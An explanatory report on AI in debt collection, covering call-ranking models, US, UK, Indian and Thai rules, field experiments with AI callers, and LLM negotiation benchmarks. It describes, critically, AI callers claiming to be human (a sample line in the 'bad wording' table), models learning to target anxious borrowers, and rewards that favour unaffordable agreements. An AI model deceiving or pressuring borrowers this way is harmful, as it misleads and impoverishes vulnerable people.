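A Dutch collection agency ran a similar trial from June 2020 to January 2021 (Zhou 2024, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*). It randomly split 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in a group of 3,885, and an algorithm decided in the other group of 3,954. The same team made the calls in both groups, so any difference came from the choice of whom to call. The algorithm's group repaid more and received fewer calls. Zhou's registry entry gives the direction of both effects but not their size, so it is unclear from the entry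 whether the gain would cover the cost of the software.

Part of the algorithm's advantage came from notes that collectors had typed after earlier calls, which contained clues about why people weren't paying. Such notes often mention illness or job loss, so a collection firm that stores its vulnerability flags separately from its ranking data could still feed the same information into the ranking through the notes.

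The Chinese lender would have lost very little by letting people choose when it rang them. Its system automatically rang borrowers who had not paid in three short periods a day. Between those periods, staff chose whom to ring, often by looking at who had recently opened the lender's app. People first called at a weekend paid 1.5 percentage points less of their overdue balance that day than people first called on a weekday, but the gap closed within a few days.

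### Why the most frightened people can get the most calls

Ranking people by the extra payment a call brings has a serious flaw. The person at the top of the invented list is frightened of collectors, so a call changes their behaviour more than anyone else's. If they don't pay, they are still near the top the next day, and the system calls again.

*EmoDebt* notes that fear can speed up repayment, so a model trained on payment records could easily learn to pick out anxious people without any data labelled "anxious". Money and Mental Health's *Debts and despair* (2023) found that one in five UK adults dreaded hearing from creditors, and estimated that 2.5 million people felt harassed by how often creditors contacted them.

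The collector can correct the ranking by giving no credit for payments made with rent money or borrowed money. In the example, a call makes 35 more of every 100 frightened people pay. If 30 of those 35 use rent money or borrow, the value of calling a frightened person falls from £140 to £20, and the person who forgot the due date moves to the top. A text would probably be enough for them. The collector needs to know something about people's finances to make this correction, but a short survey of people who paid after a call would give it a rough figure.

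Evidence that heavy pressure works is also weaker than it looks. *Tit for Tat?* (Liao, Wang and Zhou, 2019) found that defaults rose by 51% when collectors used borrowers' personal contact data without permission. This estimate relies on cases where collectors had too much work to pursue everyone, which left some borrowers alone for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. A simple comparison that ignored those reasons had suggested that the practice cut defaults by 35%.

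A ranking model can make the same error if its training data come from staff who chose whom to pressure. It may attribute payments to the pressure when they came from people who were always likely to pay. Leaving a small random group uncalled each month gives the collector a fair comparison. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, points out that conversations about the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment in the Dutch trial. Boltz, a bankruptcy lawyer, suspects that such talk may not push many people into bankruptcy either.

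*When Less Is More?* reports on reinforcement learning strategies for a microloan platform. In reinforcement learning, software learns a sequence of actions from the reward that eventually follows. When the reward covered one instalment, the best strategy used 49% fewer "harsh" actions than the platform had. When it covered the whole loan, the best strategy used 60% fewer and the platform recovered more money. However, the whole-loan strategy did little at first and became harsher towards the end, when the people who still haven't paid are likely to include many who can't.

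### How often a collector may call

American law sets the most precise limits. Regulation F, which implements the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, presumes that a collector is harassing someone if it rings them more than seven times in seven days about the same debt, or rings again within seven days of speaking to them about it. The day of the conversation counts as day one, so a collector that speaks to someone on a Monday should normally wait until the following Monday to ring again. Either side can challenge the presumption with evidence.

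The US limit on calls applies to each debt separately, so someone with ten debts, the average that PayPlan found among its British clients, could receive 70 calls a week without any collector exceeding it. Texts and emails have no weekly limit, though they must offer a way to opt out and the general ban on harassment covers them. A model that chooses channels will therefore tend to switch to texts when it reaches the call limit, and a careful collector would set its own limit on all contact with one person.

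Under the Act, a collector must also assume that calls before 8 am or after 9 pm are inconvenient, and must not ring someone at work if it knows the employer forbids it. It can't tell relatives, neighbours or colleagues about the debt. If the person asks in writing for no more contact, the collector must stop, except to confirm this or give notice of a step such as a lawsuit. The person can also tell the collector to stop using a particular channel, such as text messages.

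Since the Act mostly doesn't cover banks collecting their own debts, a bank can ring its customers more than seven times a week.

Software can count calls accurately if every call goes through one counter. A collector that runs a human call centre and an AI caller on separate systems could ring someone seven times from each. Spoken requests are harder to handle, because software has to turn a sentence like "I work nights, don't ring before noon" into a rule that every other system follows.

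Britain sets no weekly limit on the number of calls. FCA rules forbid firms from contacting customers at unreasonable times and require them to take account of customers' reasonable requests about when, where and how to contact them. Firms also can't pressure someone to pay within an unreasonably short time or to borrow money to pay a debt. Courts can treat repeated calls as harassment, and in 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld £7,500 in damages for Amanda Roberts after Bank of Scotland had made 547 calls or attempted calls.

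In an earlier case, British Gas kept sending bills and threats of legal action to Lisa Ferguson after she had moved to another supplier. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. In 2009 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, since people had programmed the computer and the company was responsible for what it sent. The same reasoning would apply to an AI caller.

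In August 2022, the Reserve Bank of India told lenders to make sure that neither they nor their recovery agents call borrowers about overdue loans before 8 am or after 7 pm, or call persistently. It also banned threatening or anonymous calls, public humiliation, and intruding on the privacy of a borrower's family, friends and referees. Chinese credit card rules, in force since 2011, let banks collect only from the cardholder and any guarantor, and forbid threats and abuse. Chinese regulators also tightly restrict calls to the "emergency contacts" whom online borrowers name when they sign up.

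### What the law asks of an AI voice

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A business therefore needs consent before it uses an AI-generated voice to call a mobile (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). A recipient can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

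The FCC has long treated a phone number on a credit application as consent to calls about that debt, so lenders and the agencies acting for them often have consent. It doesn't cover calls to a number that now belongs to someone else, and people can withdraw it. After a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, but they would struggle to hold that a synthetic voice isn't artificial. In September 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a request to let political campaigns make AI calls without consent, but the request doesn't cover debt collection.

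Thailand's Debt Collection Act specifies what a collector must say and in what order. According to *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026), a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor. Once the debtor is on the line, the collector must give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. An agent that makes every required statement but mentions the debt before checking who has answered still breaks the law.

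Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, who work for an AI company in Bangkok, built an automated caller that uses only sentences the creditor has approved. A language model chooses each sentence from a list, and ordinary software fills in the name and balance. One typical list has 57 entries, so a lawyer can read them all, and the caller can't make a threat that isn't on the list. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, so the researchers trained it on 2,506 conversations that followed 297 procedures. It then passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15 before training.

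The weaknesses are in the written procedure. The typical procedure contained 35 rules, only eight of which software could check automatically. The training and the tests came from the same document, so a mistake in it could produce an agent that behaved wrongly and still passed the tests. An audit found 11 defects, three of which the tests couldn't detect. A closed list also fails people whose situation it doesn't cover, unless the agent can pass them to a human.

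Some automated systems don't let people reach a human. In May 2026, Futurism retold a WIRED report about a Seattle man named Ben, who got a call from an AI agent called Eve about a $266 debt to a former landlord that he had already settled. Eve asked him to pay by card or bank transfer and wouldn't connect him to a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect customers caught in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. Someone in Ben's position might not count as the collector's customer. Colorado's new AI rules explicitly include debt collection in their definition of financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

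### The Chinese lender's experiments

The best evidence on how AI callers compare with people comes from Choi and colleagues' study of an online lender. The lender makes small loans, mostly to people under 30, usually at 24% a year. The data cover more than 22 million overdue cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022, and each one runs for at least a year. The median overdue amount was about 650 yuan, or $92.

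The lender's AI caller spoke in an easily recognised synthetic voice and followed a script. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the overdue amount, and usually asked for payment within two hours. Software sorted the reply into one of seven types, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time, and picked the next line. The AI could extend the deadline only to the end of the day.

The script's sample replies to borrowers who couldn't pay included "You can always find a way to raise money" and a suggestion to borrow from family or friends. The sample reply to a borrower in hospital expressed sympathy and asked whether they could pay now. The AI could also warn that the lender might contact the borrower's emergency contacts, usually parents and colleagues, who had no legal duty to pay. If a relative answered, the AI told them about the overdue bill and asked them to pass on the message.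 British rules would prohibit much of this, and an American agency would break the law by telling the relative about the debt.

#### Permanent AI calling on small debts

The lender permanently assigned the AI almost all debts with 300 yuan ($42) or less of principal remaining. Human staff took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers just below 300 yuan closely resemble those just above it, so a sudden change in repayment at that threshold is very likely to come from the calling method. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

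Choi and colleagues measured the amount recovered in each case as a share of the amount first overdue, discounting later payments at 24% a year. Permanent AI calling recovered about 4 percentage points less than the human-led group on the first day of calling. The gap peaked at 9 points after a month, when the AI had recovered 73 yuan of every 100 overdue and the human-led group 82, and was still about 5 points after a year.

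Just above the cut-off, about 80% of cases also started with the AI, so the early figures understate the difference between AI and human callers. The later recovery came about because human staff gradually gave up on old debts, while the AI kept calling borrowers who had not paid almost twice a day for a year.

#### Four days of AI, then people

The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts, with 147,424 borrowers who were late for the second time. The AI called half of them on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and people took over on day 6. People called the other half throughout.

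| Time since due date | Recovered, AI first | Recovered, humans throughout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 points |
| 5 days | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 points |
| 10 days | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 points |
| 30 days | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 points |
| 360 days | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 points |

The last gap is small, about 10 yuan ($1.50) on the average overdue amount, but it hardly closed in the 11 months after day 30. Borrowers who started with the AI were also more likely to be late again. They missed the next monthly payment 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the others, and were still 1.3 percentage points more likely to miss the twelfth.

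Choi and colleagues suspect that contact from a machine does lasting damage to the borrower's relationship with the lender. To check whether any weak start would have the same effect, they looked at weekend calls and inexperienced staff, and found that the losses from these soon disappeared. But those initial losses were much smaller, so the comparison can't show whether the machine itself caused the lasting damage. The lender also generally kept borrowers in the same group the next time they fell behind, so people in the AI group may simply have learned that only a machine would contact them in the first few days after a missed payment.

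#### Why people collected more

On the first call they answered, 65% of borrowers called by a human promised to pay, compared with 44% of those called by the AI. The human figure includes promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI figure includes only promises to pay the same day, so the two aren't fully comparable. Among borrowers who promised to pay, 54% of those who spoke to a human had paid something by the end of the day, compared with 34% of those who spoke to the AI.

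Human calls were longer and varied more in length. Staff and the automatic dialler rang each borrower an average of 6.1 times on the first day, while the AI rang 4.8 times. Either would have reached the American weekly call limit for agencies on the second day. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer gaps between AI calls explain less than 2 points of that day's 8.8-point shortfall.

Some of the remaining gap between human callers and the AI came from embarrassing borrowers in front of parents and colleagues, which few people would call good collection. By day 4, human callers were ringing emergency contacts far more often than the AI was. In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to emergency contacts before day 5, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4.

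The study measures success as money recovered for the lender, and doesn't show whether borrowers who paid the human callers could afford to. The human callers' advantage over the AI also shrinks after their salaries are deducted. On debts of around 300 yuan, the difference was no longer statistically significant after about eight months, while on larger debts human callers still did slightly better. These figures leave out the cost of recruiting and training staff, and of building the AI.

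### What language models change

The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study. The most effective stretch of upgrades raised collections over the first five days by about 3 points, but human staff then collected less on day 6, and the lasting damage didn't measurably shrink. However, all of these versions followed a script, and today's language models can converse much more freely.

In *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write new lines for China Merchants Bank's existing chatbot, based on 786 real calls, and had experts review them. In a month-long field test of about 600,000 calls, the new lines raised the recovery rate by 0.5%. The test compared two sets of scripts and did not include calls made by human collectors. The nine strategies behind the lines include "Pressure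 Through Family", and one sample reply to a borrower whose salary hasn't arrived suggests borrowing from friends or relatives. A language model trained on a collector's past calls can also learn the collector's bad practices.

Language models that negotiate freely tend to make concessions. *Everyone is unique* simulated 16 models collecting from 1,000 invented debtors, all played by another language model. Most models offered discounts or accepted low first payments to get an agreement. The researchers treat this as a failure, though most of the resulting plans were affordable.

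They then trained a small model, DebtGPT, to do better. Its reward was the sum of one score for how favourable the agreement was to the creditor and another, given by a language model, for empathy, respect, transparency and communication. DebtGPT matched the much larger GPT-4o. Affordability was measured in testing but wasn't part of the reward, so a polite call that persuaded someone to hand over their rent money could still get a high reward.

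Language models can also be very persuasive when instructed to be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is the most relevant to debt collection because it involved people giving money.

A donation differs from a debt in ways that could help or hinder an AI collector. Donors can feel good about giving, while people behind on a debt may be ashamed, short of money and already tired of calls. Choi and colleagues suggest that human callers do well because breaking a promise to a person feels worse than breaking one to a machine. Fluent conversation wouldn't remove that difference if borrowers knew they were talking to a machine, but it might remove machines' other disadvantages, such as short calls and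 an inability to handle complicated situations.

The Chinese results therefore describe the scripted callers of 2021 and 2022 well, but they are a poor guide to what a collector could do with a current model. They are too old to justify a collector's assumption that AI callers are not capable enough to do much harm.

### Whether the caller must say it is a machine

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In the US, Regulation F requires a collector to say in its first communication that it is trying to collect a debt, and FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to identify the business responsible for it, but neither requires the caller to disclose that it is AI. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with AI if the consumer clearly asks. A collector whose AI claims to be human risks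 breaking the federal ban on deception and, if the AI is Claude, Anthropic's rules.

Collectors have a financial reason not to disclose that a caller is an AI. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and others in which an AI caller was as effective as proficient human staff at selling loan renewals. When the AI began by saying it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80% (for example, from 10 in every 100 people to 2). Customers also rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

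That experiment involved an attractive offer that people were free to refuse, so the effect on debt repayment could be quite different. Borrowers at the Chinese lender could hear that the voice was synthetic, but they were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds than those called by a human. They made fewer promises to repay, though the AI's limited script may have caused that as much as its voice.

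In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) asked 3,514 people in 11 European countries to read the script of a phone call in which someone arranges to pay a debt in instalments. Half read a version with a human assistant and half a version with an AI. The AI version scored slightly lower on fairness and empathy and the same on trust in the information. The largest difference was in feeling judged. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports that a predicted 19% of readers felt stigmatised with the human and 11% with the AI.

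The participants imagined the situation and didn't have to be in debt. In the script, the person rings the agency, which is less stressful than receiving an unexpected demand, and waits ten minutes for the human but ten seconds for the AI. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a collection company. The result on stigma is still plausible, given how many people hide their debts. It gives collectors a reason to be open about using AI, because people can only feel less judged by a machine if they know it is one.

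The strongest argument for disclosure comes from the Chinese results. If people feel more bound by promises to a human, an AI that passes for human collects some payments only because people are mistaken about who is asking. Disclosure would lose collectors that money, but they have no fair claim to it. Disclosure could also protect human callers. Choi and colleagues point out that if people can no longer tell humans from AI, they may come to assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with all of them.

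### One call, worded two ways

In this invented example, a British agency called Kestrel Services rings Dana Reeves about £320 she owes Alder Bank. She is in hospital after an operation.

| Moment in the call | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Hi, it's Sophie, calling about Dana Reeves's debt." | "Hello, I'm an automated assistant from Kestrel Services. Could I speak to Dana Reeves, please?" |
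| Her brother answers | "Please tell her that her bill is seriously overdue." | "Thank you. I'll try another time. Goodbye." |
| She asks if she is talking to a robot | "No, I'm one of the team here." | "Yes, I'm a computer program. I can put you through to a person if you prefer." |
| Stating the debt | "You need to pay £320 in the next two hours." | "Alder Bank has asked us to collect £320 that you owe on a credit card. Does that sound right to you?" |
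| She explains that she is in hospital | "Sorry to hear it. Could someone in your family lend you the money?" | "I'm sorry to hear that. You don't need to do anything today. We'll stop our calls and messages until one of my colleagues has spoken to you. When would suit you, or would you rather we wrote?" |
| Closing | "If you don't pay, we'll have to ring your emergency contacts." | "We'll confirm this in writing and include details of StepChange, which gives free debt advice. To check that we're genuine, ring the number on your bank card." |

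When an automated agent phones a customer, Dana, about a debt, it can say it is calling from "Kestrel Services", a name that doesn't reveal the debt if someone else answers. After Dana says who she is, the agent should check her identity before mentioning the debt. She may reasonably refuse to give her date of birth to an unexpected caller, so the agent should accept a refusal and let her ring back through the bank. It also has to record everything she said.

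The better wording takes longer to say. At the Chinese lender, human callers cost about 1.16 yuan (16 US cents) in fixed salary per minute of conversation in the first ten days, which adds up over millions of calls. An AI caller can talk for an extra minute at almost no cost.

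## Agreeing what a person can afford to pay

Once a collector has reached the right person and that person accepts the debt, the two must agree on a payment. The amount should come from an affordability assessment, which subtracts essential costs from income and treats the remainder as the most the person can pay each month. Software now does much of this arithmetic, and researchers have begun to test language models that negotiate the terms.

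The FCA's *CONC 7.3 Treatment of customers in or approaching arrears or in default*, part of its consumer credit rulebook, requires British firms to take all reasonable steps to make repayment arrangements sustainable. They therefore can't simply accept whatever a customer offers under pressure. A plan is unlikely to be sustainable if it leaves the customer unable to afford rent, council tax, food or utilities. Any assessment of income and spending must be objective. While the customer keeps to the plan, the firm must also cut interest and charges enough to stop the balance rising.

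### From income to instalments

Debt advisers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland record a client's finances on the Standard Financial Statement, a two-page form. More than 2,000 licensed advice organisations use it, according to the Money and Pensions Service's *Supportive Debt Recovery*, and the Service wants creditors to use it too. Scotland has its own method, set out in the Accountant in Bankruptcy's *Common Financial Tool*, which trustees must use to work out contributions in bankruptcy.

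Carol, an invented client, shows how the form works.

1. The adviser adds up her income, including wages and benefits, and checks whether she is missing any benefits. Carol has £1,620 a month.
2. Fixed costs come off first. These include rent, council tax, utilities, insurance and travel, and Carol's come to £1,030. Creditors shouldn't normally dispute them, because people can rarely change them quickly.
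3. Flexible costs come off next, in three categories: food and housekeeping, personal costs, and communications and leisure. Carol spends £505. The adviser compares each category with a spending guideline and explains any excess.
4. Carol's essentials total £1,535, which leaves a surplus of £85.
5. Priority debts, such as rent arrears, unpaid council tax and fines, have the first claim on the surplus, because not paying them has the worst consequences. Carol has none. If she were paying £20 a month towards rent arrears, her other creditors would share £65.
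6. The remaining creditors share the surplus in proportion to their debts. Carol owes £5,000 in total, so a creditor with a £2,000 debt gets 40% of the £85.

| Debt | Share of total | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 40% | £34.00 |
| £1,500 | 30% | £25.50 |
| £1,000 | 20% | £17.00 |
| £500 | 10% | £8.50 |
| £5,000 | 100% | £85.00 |

These payments would clear the debts in 59 months if all four creditors froze interest. At 24% a year, interest would add about £100 in the first month, so Carol would owe more after her first payment than before it. An adviser would also ask whether five years of payments is the best option, since she might qualify for a debt relief order if she had £10 less to spare each month.

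The form lets people save a little while they repay. CPAG's *Drawing up a financial statement*, from a handbook for debt advisers, uses 2022 figures and gives the limit as 10% of available income, up to £25 a month. Carol could save £8.50 a month, which would lengthen her plan by seven months but give her about £100 after a year to cover a broken washing machine.

The spending guidelines come from a national survey of what the poorest fifth of households spend, adjusted for inflation. A client may exceed these benchmarks for a good reason, such as a special diet. One weakness is that some of those households spend little on food only because they can't afford more. A rules engine that rejects any budget above a guideline would therefore misuse the figures.

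The figures also go out of date. Under the Money and Pensions Service's *SFS Code of Conduct*, members switch to new guidelines each April, and there is a review if inflation differs from the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 2022 the Service had to replace its April figures in June. A collector whose software still used the April figures would have wrongly queried budgets that had risen only because prices had.

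When a regulated adviser sends a completed statement, the Service wants creditors to accept it as the basis for a decision and to reply within ten working days. Asking for more than the surplus counts as rejecting the statement. Creditors can still decline an offer if the figures are materially wrong, or if spending exceeds the guidelines without explanation. Creditors, particularly public bodies and providers of essential services, still do not accept statements consistently.

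Some people have no surplus. If Carol's rent rose by £100, she would be £15 short every month before paying any creditor. Her adviser might then offer each creditor a token £1 a month to keep the arrangement going while she looks for more income or applies for an insolvency procedure. It would be a mistake for software to treat the £1 as an opening bid and ask for £10, because Carol has no surplus to pay it from.

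### Reading the bank account

Filling in the form by hand can be slow, because clients have to find bills and payslips or wait for banks and suppliers to send new copies. Open Banking can make this quicker by letting people give an authorised firm access to their bank transactions. Software then labels each payment as wages, rent, groceries and so on, and turns the totals into a monthly budget.

In a trial that began in September 2023, advisers at Citizens Advice Stevenage used a tool of this kind from the payments company PayPoint. It cut the time needed to gather and review a client's finances from an average of three weeks to minutes, according to FF News' *Trial Suggests Open Banking Could Supercharge Citizens Advice Debt Support*. The figure comes from a joint announcement by the charity and PayPoint, which doesn't give the number of cases or compare the tool's budgets with those that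 advisers drew up by hand. Most of the three weeks was presumably spent waiting for documents, so the figure is a better measure of how much sooner clients got advice than of how many hours advisers saved. A shorter wait is valuable because some clients give up while looking for paperwork.

Citizens Advice has since extended its use of a digital financial review tool from another supplier, Aryza, according to Credit Connect's *Aryza extends partnership with Citizens Advice* (2026). The announcement includes no trial results. It gives the average debt of the people Citizens Advice helps as a record £9,500, which would take someone with Carol's surplus more than nine years to repay.

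Other tools ask people to enter the figures themselves. IE Hub lets someone complete one budget and send it to all their creditors that use the service. It says it works with more than 109 creditors, advice providers and other partners. Northumbrian Water uses Budgie, in which an AI assistant guides customers through the questions. The company says more than 30% of customers who had struggled to engage have been able to get help through Budgie, though this figure does not come from a controlled trial.

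Checking for unclaimed benefits may be the most useful thing these tools do. IE Hub's calculator has identified more than £204 million a year in unclaimed benefits, an average of £6,312 a person by the company's figures. That is £526 a month, about six times Carol's surplus. The average presumably covers only people with something to claim, and it is an estimate rather than money received. But a collector that finds someone an extra £500 a month improves its chances of repayment more than it could by bargaining over £85.

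A shared budget can also stop several collectors from claiming the same money. Southwark Council in London uses a single Standard Financial Statement for council tax, rent arrears, benefit overpayments and other debts, and combines them into one payment. But most creditors are separate organisations, and the Money and Pensions Service warns that digital platforms are increasingly closing the direct channels advisers use to negotiate. If an online form can't accept an adviser's statement, the client ends up with two budgets and the collector has a reason to prefer its own.

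### How a £300 refund breaks the plan

Suppose Carol's energy supplier refunds £300 that she had overpaid, and a collector's software reads three months of her bank data. The software counts the refund as income, so it records £1,920, £1,620 and £1,620 and averages them to £1,720. Her surplus appears to be £185, and the four payments rise to £74, £55.50, £37 and £18.50.

Carol is now £100 short every month. If she has already spent the refund, she can't make the first month's payments in full. If she saved all of it, the money lasts three months and the plan fails in the fourth. The FCA's rule against rising balances protects only customers who are keeping to their plan, so the collector's mistake could also lead to her being charged interest again, although the firm would still have to show forbearance.

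Robodebt also went wrong by spreading income over periods it didn't belong to. The error in Carol's case is easy to fix. The software could use the middle of the three monthly figures, £1,620, or ask her whether she expects the £300 again.

Irregular earnings are harder to assess. Someone with the same costs who earns £1,900, £1,620 and £1,340 in three different months has an average and a middle figure of £1,620, so both methods give a payment of £85. But in the worst month they are £195 short of essentials before paying any debts. A safe plan would let the payment fall to £1 in a bad month, or set aside money from good months to cover bad ones.

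Bank data can mislead in several other ways:

- Three months of transactions will usually miss a bill that arrives once a year. Car insurance of £360 costs £30 a month, and would cut Carol's real surplus to £55.
- Transactions record what someone spends, which may be less than they need. If Carol skipped meals and spent £60 less on food, the software would raise her surplus to £145.
- A loan arrives in the account as a deposit. If the software counts it as income, borrowing makes the person look better able to repay.
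- Money withdrawn in cash has no label, so the software can't tell whether it paid for food or for something less essential.

People who type in their own figures also make mistakes, and may forget an insurance bill. The safest method is to draft the statement from bank data and have the person check it. Debt advice already requires a similar check. According to CPAG, FCA rules require clients to confirm that a statement is accurate before it goes to creditors.

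### Language models that bargain

A budget sets the most that someone can pay, but the collector and the person may still negotiate over the length of the plan or a discount. Two papers, both with authors at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, test how well language models negotiate. In each, one model plays the collector and another plays the borrower, and they bargain over four terms: a discount of up to 30%, a first payment of 5% to 50%, up to 14 days to make it, and 3 to 24 monthly instalments for the rest.

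Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, made 975 artificial debt records that imitate a lender's real ones, and used 390 for testing. The model playing the borrower is given the borrower's assets, income and spending, while the model playing the collector is given only the debt details and has to obtain the rest through questions. After they agree, a simulation projects the borrower's finances over the next two years.

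The scoring uses 13 metrics. Ten fall into four groups: quality of conversation, amount recovered, speed of recovery, and the borrower's financial health. The financial health metrics are the number of days on which the borrower has very little money left and how much their assets fluctuate. The other three are combined indices, one for the creditor, one for the borrower and one overall.

Two finance professionals did the same task. They recovered 98.5% of the debt and took about 17 days to recover the first quarter of it. The models recovered 87% to 96% of the debt and took 21 to 51 days to recover the first quarter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models "over-concede", meaning they give borrowers better terms than they should.

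Wang and colleagues say the creditor's index counts twice as much as the borrower's in the overall score. But their calculation squares that factor, so the creditor's index has four times the weight in the published scores. The last column below shows the overall score recalculated with equal weights.

| Collector | Creditor's index | Borrower's health index | Overall, as published | Overall, equal weights |
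|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.840 | 0.797 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.774 | 0.688 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.732 | 0.793 | 0.743 | 0.761 |

Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4o got the best results for the creditor and the worst for the borrower, while the small Qwen-2.5-7B did the opposite. GPT-4o ranks above Qwen-2.5-7B on the published score, but well below it when the creditor's and borrower's results are weighted equally.

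Wang and colleagues added two modules to make the models firmer. A planning module sorts each borrower into one of four categories, based on current assets and future prospects, and sets the terms to aim for. A judging module reviews each of the collector's proposals before the borrower sees it. This module is supposed to be neutral, but it is instructed to pay particular attention to excessive concessions by the collector.

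With both modules, a large Qwen model's creditor index rose from 0.740 to 0.847 and its borrower index fell from 0.771 to 0.706. The published overall score rose from 0.746 to 0.814, but with equal weights it rises only from 0.755 to 0.770. On the small Qwen model, the borrower index fell from 0.793 to 0.525, and borrowers spent an average of 6.7 days in the lowest asset band over two years, up from 2.8. An average increase of about four days is small, but it could include a few people who ran out of money for weeks.

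#### Borrowers with personalities

The borrowers in that test mostly behave like calm bargainers. *Everyone is unique*, published in July 2026, introduces DebtBench, a benchmark with borrowers meant to be more realistic. It contains 11,000 invented borrowers based on 1,000 real collection conversations. Each has a background, a temperament, a level of legal and financial knowledge, and a life story such as a job loss or a medical debt. Of the 1,000 borrowers used for testing, 38% are confrontational, 31% avoidant, 25% helpless and 6% cooperative.

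Success rates ranged from 40% for Llama-3-8B to 89% for GPT-4o, with most existing models below 75%. All of these models are now old, so the rankings are a poor guide to what a collector could buy today. A more lasting problem is that success requires an agreement but no payment. The benchmark therefore counts it as a success when a simulated borrower uses the "False Compliance" strategy, which means agreeing without planning to pay.

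The results by temperament matter more than the averages. Across the models, helpless borrowers agreed to a plan 80% of the time and confrontational ones 53%. But about 9% of the plans that helpless borrowers accepted failed the paper's test of long-term affordability, compared with under 3% for confrontational borrowers. Helpless borrowers may just have been poorer. Even so, a collector that judged its system by the number of agreements would think it was doing well with helpless borrowers, and miss that their plans were the least affordable.

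The researchers trained DebtGPT, their own small model, in three steps:

1. At a given point in a conversation, the model writes several possible replies. Another language model ranks them for respect and empathy, transparency and feasibility, and the best go forward.
2. The system plays out the rest of the conversation from each of those replies, with a simulated borrower, and scores the result.
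3. Training pushes the model towards replies that led to high scores and away from those that led to low ones.

DebtGPT's reward for a whole conversation τ is a weighted sum of the agreement's value to the creditor, A(τ), and the borrower's experience, E(τ): R(τ) = w₁ × A(τ) + w₂ × E(τ). Training raised the success rate from 73.2% to 84.1% and the share of debt covered by agreements, after discounts, from 69.4% to 79.5%. Borrower satisfaction rose only from 7.17 to 7.29 out of 10, and long-term affordability barely changed. The experience part of the reward may have kept the model polite as it became firmer.

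### When a concession is a mistake

Some of the models' concessions were probably mistakes. The borrowers are instructed to seek a discount and allowed to withhold information, so a model that gives 20% off at the first hint of trouble will sometimes give it to people who could pay in full. The two professionals recovered more than every model and still left borrowers in better health than most models did. This suggests they gave concessions to the right people, although two professionals are a very small sample.

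Whether a concession is an error depends on what the person can afford, and *Everyone is unique* measures this badly. A plan passes its long-term test if 95% of the borrower's income over the life of the plan would cover the instalments, with nothing deducted for rent or food. A plan that took £1,250 a month from Carol for three months would pass. The paper's affordability rates of around 95% therefore don't show that borrowers could live on what was left. Wang and colleagues measure affordability better because their records include daily spending.

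The permitted terms are also a problem. If all four of Carol's creditors gave her the most generous deal possible in either benchmark, she would get 30% off, pay £175 within two weeks and then owe about £139 a month for two years, before any interest, but she has only £85. A collector model could succeed with Carol only by getting her to agree to payments she can't afford, and a model that recognised this and stopped would be scored as failing. The terms come from Chinese lending and weren't designed for a British budget, but a British firm that copied either benchmark would have the same problem.

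Both benchmarks also have only one creditor. If the collector of Carol's £2,000 debt holds firm and gets £60 a month instead of £34, the other three creditors have to share £25 instead of £51. The collector's score goes up, but Carol's total payment hasn't changed, and the extra £26 comes from creditors who accepted their fair share. If those creditors respond by using firm negotiators too, the money has to come out of her rent, as it did for some borrowers under the harsher policy in the two-policy example.

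In one published comparison, an unemployed borrower called Leo asks for a discount and smaller payments. An untrained model gives him a discount, a first payment of 15% and a year to pay the rest. DebtGPT refuses any discount and settles on 20% up front, also with a year for the rest, and the researchers present this as the better result. Neither published exchange includes a question about what Leo spends on rent or food, so nobody can tell which plan he could keep to, if either. Those figures might have shown that he could afford DebtGPT's terms, or that he should be paying £1 a month and talking to a debt adviser.

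### What a sound agreement needs

The collector or adviser should check the figures with the person before anyone agrees to a payment. An automated system can show the budget line by line, flag unusual deposits and prompt the person to include annual bills. The FCA also wants firms, where possible, to give customers a record of the assessment to share with other lenders and advisers. The negotiating model should then be unable to persuade the person to pay more than the surplus. Ordinary software can enforce this limit by rejecting any agreement above it, just as it can stop a chatbot from quoting the wrong balance.

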